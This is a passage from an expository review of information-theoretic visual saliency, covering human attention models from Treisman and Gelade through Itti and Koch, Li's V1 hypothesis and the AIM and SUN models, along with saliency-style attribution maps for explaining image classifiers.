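# Information-theoretic visual saliency in human perception and in explanations of machine-learning models

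## What a saliency map is, and the measures of information it uses

A saliency map assigns a number to each place in an image, with higher numbers at the places that matter more. Vision scientists use the map to predict where a person will look, while machine-learning researchers use it to mark the parts of an input that a model's output depended on. The vision-science meaning goes back to a 1985 proposal by Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman, and the machine-learning meaning spread with neural networks in the 2010s.

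A *perceptual saliency map* shows how strongly each place in an image should draw a viewer's attention, and an *attribution map* shows how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. People who make attribution maps mostly call them saliency maps, so readers often have to work out from context which kind is meant.

*Visual Salience* (Itti, 2007) defines salience as the perceptual quality that makes some things stand out from their neighbours and immediately grab attention. A perceptual saliency map expresses that quality as a number. *Computational models* (2015) defines the map so that this number represents only how salient something is, not what makes it salient, so a red berry among leaves and a flickering lamp can get the same value.

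Machine-learning definitions are looser. The definition in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) covers any method that gives each pixel a value for its importance to the model's prediction. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines the value more narrowly as the gradient, the rate at which the model's score for its predicted class changes as that pixel changes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain in a survey, quoted in *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?* (Raman, Hung and Loog, 2022), that "there is absolutely no consistency behind what is known as saliency maps".

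### One photograph, two maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs on which researchers used to test image classifiers. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and applies a simple linear rule to the summary. The two were about equally good at recognising horses. The network's average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking pictures with horses above pictures without, was 81.6, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5.

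The researchers then made attribution maps by dividing each model's output score among the pixels. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in years of use.

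People look mostly at the object in pictures like this one. Papadopoulos, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Training object class detectors from eye tracking data*, recorded the eye movements of five viewers for each of 6,270 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, including photographs of horses. On average, 75.2% of the places where viewers rested their eyes lay inside the box that marks the object, and on animals viewers looked mostly at the head. The study did not include the tagged photograph, and its viewers had a task (pressing a button for "horse" or "cow"), so applying the result to the tagged photograph takes a small inference. A stray glance might well go to the corner, but a good perceptual saliency map of that photograph would surely be bright on the horse, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's attribution map is bright on the tag.

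Neither map is mistaken, because they describe different things. The photograph has a separate attribution map for each model being explained, while a perceptual map always describes human viewers and can be checked with an eye tracker. Attribution maps have no eye-tracking record to be checked against, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had to test theirs by altering the picture and observing the output. The textbook describes bright pixels as the ones a network is "looking at", and rightly puts the phrase in quotation marks, because an ordinary image classifier processes all the pixels at once rather than shifting its gaze.

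### Attention, fixations and the AUC

Suppose a screen shows 100 bars, 99 of them vertical and one horizontal. Viewers notice the horizontal bar without being told to look for it. This is *bottom-up* attention, which is driven by the stimulus. It relies on *preattentive* processing, which covers the whole visual field before attention settles anywhere. If an experimenter asks for the leftmost vertical bar, viewers will look to the left edge. This is *top-down* attention, which is guided by goals and knowledge. According to *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001), the two can operate in parallel, and bottom-up saliency depends critically on the surroundings. For example, the horizontal bar would not stand out among 99 other horizontal bars.

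The two kinds of attention are hard to separate in practice. In *An Eye-Tracking Dataset for Animal-Centric Pascal Object Classes*, Gilani, Subramanian and colleagues had 40 students view one block of animal photographs freely and search another block for every animal. In pictures with several animals, students took 0.40 seconds to look at half of them when searching and 0.48 seconds when viewing freely. But about a third of early fixations landed on animals in both conditions, and students looked mainly at faces in both. People's own interests still seem to guide where they look when they are free to look at anything.

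A *fixation* is a pause of the eye on one place, and a *saccade* is the quick jump to the next. The eye jumps several times a second because only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, sees in fine detail. Fixations are a good but imperfect measure of attention. *Linking attentional processes and conceptual problem solving* describes a model of gaze in which attention and gaze coincide at the start of a fixation, and attention then moves to the next target about 80 milliseconds before the eye does.

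An eye tracker films the eyes to measure where on the screen they point. Papadopoulos and colleagues' tracker sampled both eyes 1,000 times a second with a typical resolution of 0.25 to 0.5 degrees of visual angle, which is half a centimetre or less on a screen 60 cm away. Each session began with a calibration in which the viewer looked at nine known points. The researchers discarded the first fixation on every picture because it nearly always fell on the cross shown before the picture. This left about 178,000 fixations, or 5.7 per viewer per picture.

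Researchers most often score a perceptual saliency map against fixation data using the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) treats the map as a detector of fixated places. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of fixations that land where the map is above the threshold, and the false positive rate is, roughly, the share of the remaining places where the map is above it. Lowering the threshold from high to low traces a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under that curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that performs at chance scores 0.5.

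For example, a map of the bars might give a high value to the horizontal bar and the same low value to all the others. If a viewer makes ten fixations, eight on the horizontal bar and two on different vertical bars, a threshold between the two values catches 80% of the fixations with no false positives. A threshold below both values catches all the fixations, but every unfixated bar becomes a false positive. The curve therefore rises in a straight line from 0.8 on the vertical axis to 1, and the area under it is 0.9. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen fixation has a higher map value than a randomly chosen unfixated bar, with a tie counted as half.

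The AUC depends on which unfixated places are used for comparison. Some versions use every pixel and some a random sample. Another uses places that people fixated in other pictures, which guards against rewarding a map merely for being bright in the middle, where viewers tend to look anyway. In every version, only the rank order of the map's values matters, as *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out. The AUC would stay at 0.9 whether the horizontal bar's value were slightly higher than the others or a thousand times higher, so a theory has to specify how much more salient the bar is.

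### Measures of information

Information theory supplies them from probabilities. Pick one of the 100 bars at random. The chance that it is horizontal is 0.01 and the chance that it is vertical is 0.99. The *self-information* of an outcome x, also called its *surprisal*, is

I(x) = −log₂ p(x)

The probabilities of independent events multiply, so taking the logarithm makes their information add. Base 2 gives the result in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single fair coin toss. Seeing the horizontal bar gives −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits, about as surprising as six or seven heads in a row, while seeing a vertical bar gives only −log₂ 0.99 = 0.014 bits.

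Placing each of those numbers at the position of its bar gives a perceptual saliency map. Raman and colleagues build on this definition, in which a place is more salient the larger the −log p of its features. A *feature* is any measured property of the place, such as its colour, its orientation or the response of a filter. The definition leaves two choices open. The first is which feature to measure. If all the bars are black and the feature is colour, every bar has a value of zero bits and the map is flat. The second is the collection in which to count the feature. Here it was the display itself, but it could be everything the viewer has ever seen, where horizontal edges are not rare.

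*Entropy* is the average self-information of a distribution:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the bars, the entropy is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.014, or 0.08 bits. This average is low because the 6.64-bit outcome is so rare. A display of 50 vertical and 50 horizontal bars has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, yet no bar stands out because each carries 1 bit. Entropy describes the whole display and self-information describes a single item, so high entropy doesn't mean that anything in the display is salient.

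The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when outcomes follow P. Let P be the orientations that the viewer above fixated, 80% horizontal and 20% vertical, and let Q be the orientations on the screen, 1% horizontal and 99% vertical. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.8 × log₂ (0.8/0.01) + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2/0.99), or 4.60 bits. Someone who expected the eye to land on bars at random would be that much more surprised by each fixation, on average, than someone who knew the viewer's habits. If the viewer's fixations matched the proportions on the screen, the divergence would be zero. It is never negative, but it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the answer, in this case to 2.22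 bits. If Q gives zero probability to something that happens under P, the divergence is infinite.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ (p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)))

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. Suppose 50 of the bars are in the left half of the screen and 50 in the right, and the horizontal bar is on the left. Let X be the orientation of a randomly chosen bar and Y its half of the screen. Their mutual information is 0.01 bits, which is small, but the total uncertainty about orientation is only 0.08 bits.

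The *pointwise* form is the logarithm for one pair of values, without the averaging. For "horizontal" and "left" it is log₂ (0.01 / (0.01 × 0.5)), which is 1 bit, because a bar has an even chance of being on the left and learning that it is horizontal makes that certain. For "vertical" and "left" it is −0.015 bits, because a vertical bar is slightly less likely than average to be on the left. Pointwise values can be negative, though their average, the mutual information, can't. A saliency map needs a value for each part of one particular input, so the pointwise form suits it better than an average over all possible inputs.

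These calculations are simple because each bar was either vertical or horizontal. Most image features vary continuously, so the probability of any exact value is zero. Self-information is then calculated from a *probability density*, the amount of probability per unit of the feature. A density can exceed 1, which makes the self-information negative. Suppose the tilts of some nearly vertical bars are spread evenly over a range of half a degree. The density must be 2 per degree for the total probability to be 1. The self-information of every tilt in the range is therefore −log₂ 2, or −1 bit, which taken literally is a negative amount of surprise.

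If the same tilts are measured in minutes of arc, 60 to the degree, the range is 30 minutes, the density is 1/30, and the self-information is 4.91 bits, although the bars have not changed. *Differential entropy*, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, replaces the sum with an integral, h(Y) = −∫ p(y) log₂ p(y) dy, and changes with the unit in the same way. Raman and colleagues cite the general rule, h(aY) = h(Y) + log |a|. Converting degrees to minutes multiplies every tilt by 60 and so adds log₂ 60, or 5.91 bits.

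Changing the units of a feature adds the same constant to its self-information everywhere, so the ranking of places in the saliency map, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. A nonlinear change of scale can change the ranking. For example, recording the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness itself stretches the dark end of the scale and lowers the density there, so dark places gain self-information relative to bright ones. KL divergence and mutual information don't change, because each uses a ratio of two densities over the same quantity and the stretching cancels.

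## The first saliency maps, 1980 to 2002

The first perceptual saliency maps, which used no probabilities, grew out of research on visual search. Psychologists timed people looking for a target among other items, and researchers tried to explain those times with networks of simple, neuron-like units.

### Searching for one feature or for two

Treisman and Gelade showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). The viewers pressed one key if a target letter was on the card and another if it was not. The other letters, called distractors, were always brown Ts and green Xs. In some sessions the target was a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the brown Ts, so only the *conjunction* of colour and shape sets it apart. In other sessions the target was any blue letter or any S, each of which has a feature that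 no distractor has.

Each extra letter on the card lengthened the average search by this much:

| Target | Target on the card | No target on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S (single feature) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |
| Green T (conjunction) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |

Linear fits to these times give about 1.26 seconds for a successful search among 30 letters when the target was the green T, and 0.54 seconds when it was the blue letter or S. When the card held only one letter, people recognised the green T as fast as the other targets, so the conjunction isn't hard to see in itself.

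Treisman and Gelade inferred that people find a single feature by processing the whole card at once, and a conjunction by checking the letters one at a time. Someone checking one at a time has to go through every letter to be sure the target is missing, but finds a target after checking about half of them on average. The slope with a target should therefore be about half the slope without one, and the measured ratio was 0.43. The 25.1 ms slope for single-feature searches without a target fits less well, because processing the whole card at once should make that slope nearly flat too. They suggested that people tend to scan the card anyway when nothing stands out.

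The difficulty of conjunction searches evidently doesn't explain by itself why people check items one by one. Treisman and Gelade made a conjunction search harder by making its shapes and colours more alike. The slope rose from 20.5 to 55.1 ms per letter, but the times still rose in a straight line with the number of items. They also had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. This was slower than the search for the green T and sometimes took three seconds, yet the times did not rise in a straight line.

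When people searched for an R, each extra letter added 27.2 ms to the search time if the distractors were Ps and Qs, but only 9.7 ms if they were Ps and Bs. This was surprising because people mistake an R for a B far more often than for a Q. Treisman and Gelade argued that viewers searching among Ps and Qs have to check that the parts of a letter belong together, because a P and the tail of a Q make an R.

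From these results they built *feature-integration theory*, in which the visual system first registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically across the whole scene, with a separate map for each. Attention then moves from place to place and joins the features at each one into an object. Without attention the features can be joined wrongly, so a person who glimpses a red O and a blue X may report a blue O. Later experiments found no sharp division between the two kinds of search. People find some conjunctions quickly, and the slopes form a continuum from flat to steep.

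### One map for the whole scene

Feature-integration theory explains why attention has to visit places one at a time, but it doesn't specify which place comes next. Koch and Ullman proposed a mechanism for choosing the next place, first in a 1984 MIT memo, *Selecting One Among the Many*, and then in a 1985 journal article, *Shifts in selective visual attention*. Itti and Koch credit them with the first explicit design for controlling attention that real neurons could plausibly carry out.

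The design starts with Treisman and Gelade's feature maps, one each for colour, orientation, direction of movement and so on. Within a map, neighbouring units inhibit one another, so a red blob among green blobs produces a stronger response than a red blob among red ones. All the feature maps then feed a single saliency map.

A *winner-take-all* network finds the highest value in this map and suppresses the rest. Koch and Ullman showed that the simplest such network, in which every unit inhibits every other, doesn't work in general. If the inhibition is strong enough to leave only one unit active, the network settles reliably only when the largest input exceeds the sum of all the others, and otherwise it can oscillate. They proposed a network that works like a knockout tournament. Small groups of units compare their activity, the strongest unit in each group advances to the next round, and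 a second set of units traces the overall winner's path back to its place on the map. With a million inputs, about the number of fibres in the optic nerve, and groups of ten, the network needs six rounds up and six back down, and at most 2.2 million neurons. Koch and Ullman judged that these twelve steps were broadly compatible with the 30 to 50 ms that a shift of attention takes.

After the network selects a place, its properties go to a central store where the brain can combine them. The place then loses its activity in the saliency map, and the network selects the next most conspicuous place. Researchers call this loss of activity *inhibition of return*, because it keeps attention from returning immediately to the same place. Experiments in 1982 had found a similar effect lasting more than half a second. Koch and Ullman added preferences for nearby places and for places with similar features,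 so that attention could explore a single object before jumping across the scene.

### The algorithm of 1998

Niebur and Koch (1995), in *Control of Selective Visual Attention*, built a working version that took images from a video camera and included a map for change over time. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, described the version for still images that became standard.

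The program builds an image pyramid from a colour image, usually 640 by 480 pixels. It makes eight copies, each blurred and half the width and height of the one before, which gives nine scales numbered 0 to 8. A pixel at scale 2 summarises a block of about 4 by 4 original pixels, and a pixel at scale 8 summarises a block of about 256 by 256.

**Channels.** At every scale the program computes intensity, colour and orientation. Intensity is the average of the red, green and blue values, I = (r + g + b)/3. For colour, the program first divides r, g and b by I, which separates hue from brightness, and sets them to zero in the darkest parts of the image, where people can't see hue. It then computes four values:

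R = r − (g + b)/2
G = g − (r + b)/2
B = b − (r + g)/2
Y = (r + g)/2 − |r − g|/2 − b

The program sets negative results to zero. A grey pixel has equal r, g and b, so it scores zero on all four. For orientation, the program applies Gabor filters at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each filter responds to stripes and edges at its angle.

**Centre-surround differences.** Many neurons in the visual system respond to differences between a small area and its surroundings. The program imitates them by subtracting a coarse scale from a fine one. The centre is a pixel at scale 2, 3 or 4, and the surround is the corresponding pixel three or four scales coarser, giving six pairs of scales. If a spot has intensity 200 and its surround averages 80, the map's value there is 120, and if the spot is as bright as its background, the value is zero.

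For colour, the program compares red with green, and blue with yellow. The paper's formula for red and green is |(R(c) − G(c)) ⊖ (G(s) − R(s))|, where c is the centre scale, s the surround scale and ⊖ subtraction across scales. As printed, it gives zero for a red spot on an equally strong green background and a high value for uniform red. The paper's text describes neurons that behave the opposite way, so the surround terms seem to be reversed. The program uses six pairs of scales for each feature, which gives 6 maps for intensity, 12 for the two colour comparisons and 24 for the four orientations, or 42 in total.

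If the program added the 42 maps directly, noise in 41 of them could hide a strong response in the other. It therefore normalises each map first. It rescales every map to the same range, from 0 to a maximum M, finds the average m̄ of the local peaks other than the highest, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m̄)².

If M is 10 and a map has one peak of 10 and other peaks averaging 2, the multiplier is (10 − 2)², or 64. The highest peak becomes 640 and the others about 128. If the other peaks average 8, the multiplier is only 4. If all the peaks are equal, it is 0 and the map vanishes. In the display of 99 vertical bars and one horizontal bar, the maps for vertical lines have many similar peaks and almost disappear, while the maps for horizontal lines have one strong peak and are amplified. The horizontal bar is therefore the most salient, as it is when self-information is the measure, although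 the program has not estimated any probabilities.

**Summation.** The program resizes all the maps to scale 4, a 40 by 30 grid for a 640 by 480 image, and adds them up within each channel to produce one *conspicuity map* each for intensity, colour and orientation. It normalises these three maps in the same way and averages them. Itti and colleagues kept the channels separate until this point because they hypothesised that similar features compete for saliency, while different kinds of feature contribute independently.

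The average feeds a layer of simulated neurons that build up charge, and the neuron at the most salient place reaches its threshold first. The focus of attention moves there, covering a disc with a radius of one sixth of the image's shorter side. The model then suppresses that area for 500 to 900 ms of simulated time, which is called inhibition of return, and the focus jumps to the next place after 30 to 70 ms. In one street photograph, the model first selected an orange telephone box, which produced a very strong response in the colour map.

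Itti and colleagues ran the model on displays like those of Treisman and Gelade. The model always selected the target first when it had a unique colour, intensity, orientation or size, however many distractors there were. When the target was the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, search time increased linearly with the number of distractors. Normalisation accounts for both results. A unique feature produces a map with one peak, but red and horizontal are both common in the conjunction display, so no map has a single peak at the target, and the model finds it only by visiting locations one after another.

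The model's results on photographs were harder to judge because, as Itti and colleagues acknowledged, they had no objective reference. The model mostly selected faces, flags, people, buildings and vehicles. They compared its selections with a simple measure of fine detail, because an earlier eye-tracking study had found more detail at the places people fixated than at random places. Across 258 images, the first place the model selected had 2.5 times the average amount of detail and the eighth had 1.6 times. In images with speckle noise, however, detail was high throughout the noisy area while saliency was low, and saliency better matched the researchers' own impression of what stood out. They did not test the model against gaze recordings in this paper, though others later did.

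Krasovskaya and MacInnes (2019), in *Salience Models*, attribute the model's influence partly to its scope. It produces a sequence of fixations from an image, so researchers can test its predictions of both where and when attention moves. It includes little top-down attention beyond the option of weighting some features more than others.

### A map in the primary visual cortex

Neuroscientists have proposed several locations for the saliency map, including the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, and an area of the parietal cortex. Koch and Ullman had suggested that it might lie much earlier in the visual pathway, in the relay station between the eye and the cortex or in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In the late 1990s the vision scientist Zhaoping Li developed a theory, now known as the *V1 saliency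 hypothesis*, that V1 holds the map.

In Li's theory, the saliency of a place is the response of the most active V1 neuron there, whichever feature that neuron prefers. The theory has no separate master map and no summation. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the scene, and many prefer a particular orientation or colour. Nearby neurons with the same preference suppress one another. In a field of vertical bars, a neuron responding to a lone horizontal bar fires faster than those responding to the vertical bars because it is not suppressed in this way.

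Li simulated this with a model of V1 whose connections follow the known anatomy. In one display, the target was a cross among vertical bars, all of equal contrast. The average response to a bar was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.034. The response to the horizontal bar of the cross was 0.4, almost seven standard deviations above the average, which is consistent with how quickly people find the cross. When the target is instead a vertical bar among crosses, it has no feature that the crosses lack, and both people and the model do worse.

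The hypothesis also led to the unexpected prediction that an item can attract the gaze because it reaches a different eye from its neighbours, even though people usually can't tell which eye an image came from. Many V1 neurons respond mainly to one eye, whereas almost all neurons in higher visual areas respond to both. Suppose a display appears to contain many identical Xs and a single O, but one X reaches only the right eye and everything else reaches only the left. That X looks like the others, but if V1 guides attention, it should attract the gaze because neurons preferring the right eye escape suppression at its location.

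Li reported such an effect in 2008. People searching for a visibly different item often looked first at an item shown to a different eye from the rest, even though they could not reliably guess whether the display contained one. Other researchers reproduced the result. It is strong evidence that V1 contributes to bottom-up attention, because a map that relied only on signals from higher areas would have almost no information about which eye saw the item. It doesn't rule out a further map downstream that combines V1's signals with others. Itti and colleagues could also add eye-of-origin feature maps to their model, but they would be fitting a result that Li had predicted. Recordings from monkeys and brain imaging have since supported Li's hypothesis, though some data conflict with it.

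### What the numbers measure

In Li's theory, saliency is the firing rate of a neuron. The values on the 1998 model's map have no such physical meaning, and they would be different if the model cubed the difference between the peaks instead of squaring it. Itti and colleagues chose the features, the four angles, the pairs of scales and the equal weights by hand, guided by what neuroscientists knew about the visual system and by whether the results looked right. The squared difference, for example, roughly imitates the way neurons with similar preferences inhibit each other.

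Some of these choices are doubtful even on the evidence of the time. Itti and Koch reported in 2001 that features contribute to saliency with different strengths, and that training and the viewer's task can change the balance, whereas the 1998 model weights intensity, colour and orientation equally. Normalisation can also remove objects that stand out. Two identical red flowers in a green field might each produce a peak of 10 in the colour map, with no other peaks. The highest peak and the average of the others are then both 10, so the multiplier is zero and the flowers disappear from the map. If the field also produces eight faint peaks of 2, the average of the other peaks falls to 2.9, the multiplier rises to about 51, and the flowers reappear. A viewer would probably notice the flowers with or without the faint peaks.

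*A saliency-based search mechanism for overt and covert shifts of visual attention* (2000) focused on how to combine different kinds of feature. Other researchers used different methods. Jeremy Wolfe's model defined saliency as the likelihood that a place held the target of a search, given both the contrast there and what the viewer was looking for. Ruggero Milanese and colleagues adjusted the map step by step to minimise a quantity with four terms, one of which favoured places that excited several feature maps at once. Researchers could compare the results of these methods, but they had no principle from which to derive the right one.

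Li's theory describes how neurons with the same preference suppress one another, but does not explain why a visual system should work that way. One possible reason is that a repeated item is easy to predict from its neighbours and so gives the viewer little new information. This predictability can be expressed as a probability, and from about 2001 vision scientists began to define saliency in terms of that probability.

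## Saliency as rarity, 2001 to 2009

Probability-based saliency models estimate how likely each part of an image is and assign higher saliency to the less likely parts. In the early 2000s, researchers disagreed about which measure of information to use, and several started with entropy.

### The entropy of a small window

Kadir and Brady (2001), in *Saliency, Scale and Image Description*, took their measure of saliency from a 1998 thesis by Gilles, who wanted to align pairs of aerial reconnaissance photographs. This requires small patches that a program can find in both pictures. Gilles looked for patches with unpredictable contents, measured by the entropy of the grey levels in a small window around each pixel. The probability of each grey level is its share of the window's pixels. A window that is all one grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window in which 16 grey levels are equally common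 has 4 bits. Shuffling the pixels within a window doesn't change its entropy.

Gilles had considered measuring rarity instead, and Kadir and Brady repeat his two objections to it. First, rarity is necessary for saliency but not sufficient, because if everything in a picture were rare, nothing would stand out. Second, rarity depends on how finely one describes the picture, since a very detailed description makes every patch unique and a crude one makes no patch unusual.

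Entropy had its own problem with texture. When Kadir and Brady ran Gilles's method on a video of a person walking in a park, it selected the head and feet, but also many windows on the trees and bushes, and these windows jumped around from frame to frame. Foliage contains many grey levels in roughly equal proportions, so its entropy is high everywhere, even though no leaf stands out.

They solved this by varying the size of the window. At each pixel, the program finds the window sizes at which entropy peaks, then multiplies the entropy by a weight that measures how quickly the mix of grey levels changes as the window grows. Around a dark ball on a lawn, the mix changes abruptly once the window is larger than the ball, so the weight is high. In the middle of a hedge, a larger window only takes in more similar leaves, so the weight is close to zero.

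Kadir and Brady's program worked well for finding the same regions in different views of an object. In two views 15 degrees apart, it selected 29 and 28 regions and matched 18 of them. Kadir and Brady judged by eye whether the regions looked salient, and did not compare them with eye movements.

### The empty patch among the candles

In 2005, Bruce and Tsotsos argued in *Saliency Based on Information Maximization* that self-information is a better predictor of where people look than entropy. Their example was a photograph crowded with candles of various colours and orientations, with an empty patch on the left. People look at the patch, which has the lowest entropy in the picture but the highest self-information, because blank areas are rare among so many candles. The evidence is informal, since Bruce and Tsotsos give no count of fixations and describe the effect as a tendency in one place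 and as invariable in another.

Entropy depends only on what is inside the window, whereas self-information compares the window with the rest of the picture. If 100 bars all have different tilts, the entropy of the display is 6.64 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for a display of 99 vertical bars and one horizontal bar, yet no bar stands out. Self-information gives every bar the same value, so its map is correctly flat.

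But Gilles's objections still apply. Every bar here has 6.64 bits, the same as the lone horizontal bar in the other display. Self-information can therefore rank the places within a picture, but its size doesn't show whether anything stands out. The value also depends on how the bars are described. If a program sorts the tilts into 20 bins of 9 degrees, with five bars in each, every bar here drops to 4.32 bits, while the lone horizontal bar stays at 6.64.

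In 2008, Hou and Zhang's *Dynamic Visual Attention* introduced a measure that meets the first objection. They described a picture by the responses of 192 filters and let p be one filter's share of the total response. Their measure, the *incremental coding length*, is the rate at which the entropy of these shares rises as one filter becomes more active. This rate is −log p − H, the filter's surprisal minus the average surprisal. (Their printed formula has two further terms, which are tiny with this many filters.) Applied to the orientations of the bars, the measure is 6.64 − 0.08 = 6.56 bits for the lone horizontal bar. In the display where every bar has a different tilt, it is 6.64 − 6.64 = 0 for each bar.

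### From a patch to a number of bits

Bruce and Tsotsos's model, later known as AIM (Attention by Information Maximization), measures the self-information of a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch consists of 147 numbers. The simplest way to find a patch's probability would be to count how often it occurs in the picture, but Gilles's second objection applies here, because a picture of 340 by 255 pixels has fewer than 87,000 patches and almost all of them would be unique.

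Bruce and Tsotsos avoided this problem with *independent component analysis* (ICA), which finds a set of basic patterns whose weighted sums can make any patch. It chooses the patterns so that the weights are as statistically independent of one another as possible. They ran it on 360,000 patches from 3,600 photographs of natural scenes. Patterns learned this way resemble the small edges and colour contrasts that neurons in V1 respond to.

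Given a new picture, the program computes the weights v₁, v₂ and so on for the patch around every pixel. For each pattern, it then estimates how common each weight is across the picture. It does this by placing a narrow bell curve K at the weight of every one of the N pixels and averaging the curves:

p(v) = (1/N) Σ K(v − vⱼ)

A weight that many other pixels nearly share lies under many of these curves and gets a high density. Because the weights are roughly independent, the probability of the whole patch is the product of the separate densities, and its self-information is a sum:

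S = −Σ log p(vᵢ)

Suppose there are only two patterns, and a patch's weight for the first occurs in 1% of the picture and its weight for the second occurs in half of it. The patch then has a probability of 0.005 and a self-information of 6.64 + 1, or 7.64 bits. Finally, the program blurs the map to allow for the loss of detail away from the fovea, since the best place to look may be the middle of a cluster of salient things rather than any one of them.

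Itti and colleagues had only hypothesised that different kinds of feature contribute to saliency independently. The sum gives a reason for this, because the surprisals of independent features add. In Li's theory, by contrast, only the most active neuron at a place counts. ICA makes the weights as independent as possible, but not always fully independent, so the sum counts some information twice when two patterns tend to occur together.

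A network of simple units can do the same calculation. Each unit responds to one pattern at one place, and the network compares its response with those of units for the same pattern elsewhere. The more of these other units respond similarly, the higher the estimated probability of the response and the lower its saliency. In effect, units with the same preference inhibit one another, as Li's neurons do, which reduces the response to predictable input. The network uses the probability of only one value at a time, so it doesn't have to represent the whole distribution. Bruce and Tsotsos did not know whether an equally plausible circuit could compute entropy.

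The match with V1 is looser than it may seem, because the tested version of the model counts every pixel in the picture equally, however far away, whereas in Li's theory only nearby neurons suppress one another. The model's equations also allow a smaller surround, or one whose influence fades with distance.

### A near tie

To test the model, Bruce and Tsotsos recorded the eye movements of 20 people looking at 120 colour photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, for four seconds each. The viewers were told only to look. The AUC was 0.7288 for the new model and 0.7277 for the model of Itti and colleagues.

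Without a margin of error for either score, a difference of 0.0011 can't show that one model is better, and Bruce and Tsotsos claimed only that theirs was on a par with the other. They were encouraged that a single principle had matched a model with many hand-made choices. That is a real gain, although they still had to choose the patch size, the width of the bell curves and the area over which to count. They made these choices for simplicity, without tuning them to the gaze data, and reported that the choices did not seem to matter much.

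The tie is weak evidence that rarity attracts people's gaze. In most photographs, the places that differ from their surroundings are also rare in the picture as a whole, so a model of contrast and a model of rarity will often pick the same places. Equal scores don't mean that the two maps are alike, because each model could do well on different pictures. Viewers' habit of looking at the middle of the screen also affects both scores. Pictures on which the models disagree, like the photograph of the candles, would be a much better test, but the AUC averages them with all the others.

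Bruce and Tsotsos's model did better in later tests. Hou and Zhang reran the comparison on the same 120 photographs and obtained scores of 0.7271 for Itti and colleagues' model, 0.7697 for Bruce and Tsotsos's and 0.7928 for their own. They warned that their way of drawing the curve shifted scores by about 0.003 from the published ones. Bruce and Tsotsos's score rose by more than ten times that, from 0.7288, so Hou and Zhang were probably running a different version of the model or different settings, though they don't say so. Such details evidently affected the score more than the difference between contrast and rarity had in 2005. *Saliency, attention, and visual search* (Bruce and Tsotsos, 2009) reported that an extended version predicted fixations better than competing models on two data sets and reproduced various findings from visual search experiments.

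### Rarity as evidence for a target

Bruce and Tsotsos assumed that people move their eyes to gather as much information as possible. In 2008 Lingyun Zhang and colleagues reached almost the same formula by assuming instead that people look around to find things. Their model, SUN (Saliency Using Natural statistics), defines the saliency of a place as the probability that it holds a target.

Let f be the features at a place, l its location, and C = 1 the event that a target is there. Bayes' rule gives

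p(C=1 | f, l) = p(f, l | C=1) p(C=1) / p(f, l)

SUN assumes that features and locations are independent of each other, both across scenes in general and among targets. This is only roughly true, since blue is more common at the top of outdoor photographs. It lets each joint probability split into a product, and taking logarithms leaves three terms:

log p(C=1 | f, l) = −log p(f) + log p(f | C=1) + log p(C=1 | l)

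The first term is the self-information of the features. The second measures how well they match the target, and the third measures how likely a target is at that location.

Suppose someone is looking for red berries. In the scenes they know, 1% of places are red, and 80% of berries are red. A red spot gets 6.64 bits for its rarity and loses 0.32 bits because not every berry is red, which leaves 6.32. If one place in a thousand at that height on the bush holds a berry, the third term, for location, is −9.97 bits. The total is −3.64 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08 that the spot holds a berry. If half of all places are green but only 1% of berries are green, a green spot gets 1 bit for its rarity and loses 6.64 because so few berries are green, which leaves −5.64 bits before the location term is added.

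The first two terms together equal

log [p(f, C=1) / (p(f) p(C=1))]

which is the pointwise mutual information between the features and the target. Seeing red multiplies the probability of a target by 80, and seeing green multiplies it by 0.02. The formula also explains why rarity should matter to someone searching. If half of all places were red, the same 80% of red berries would make a red spot only 1.6 times as likely as average to be a berry.

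When people look at a picture with no target in mind, SUN drops the second and third terms and only −log p(f) remains. Zhang and colleagues reported that this bottom-up part predicted fixations as well as or better than the leading models of the time. The formula looks identical to AIM's, but AIM estimates the probabilities from the picture being viewed, while SUN estimates them once, from a collection of natural-scene photographs that stands in for what a person has seen while growing up, and applies them to every new picture.

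### Why swapping target and distractors matters

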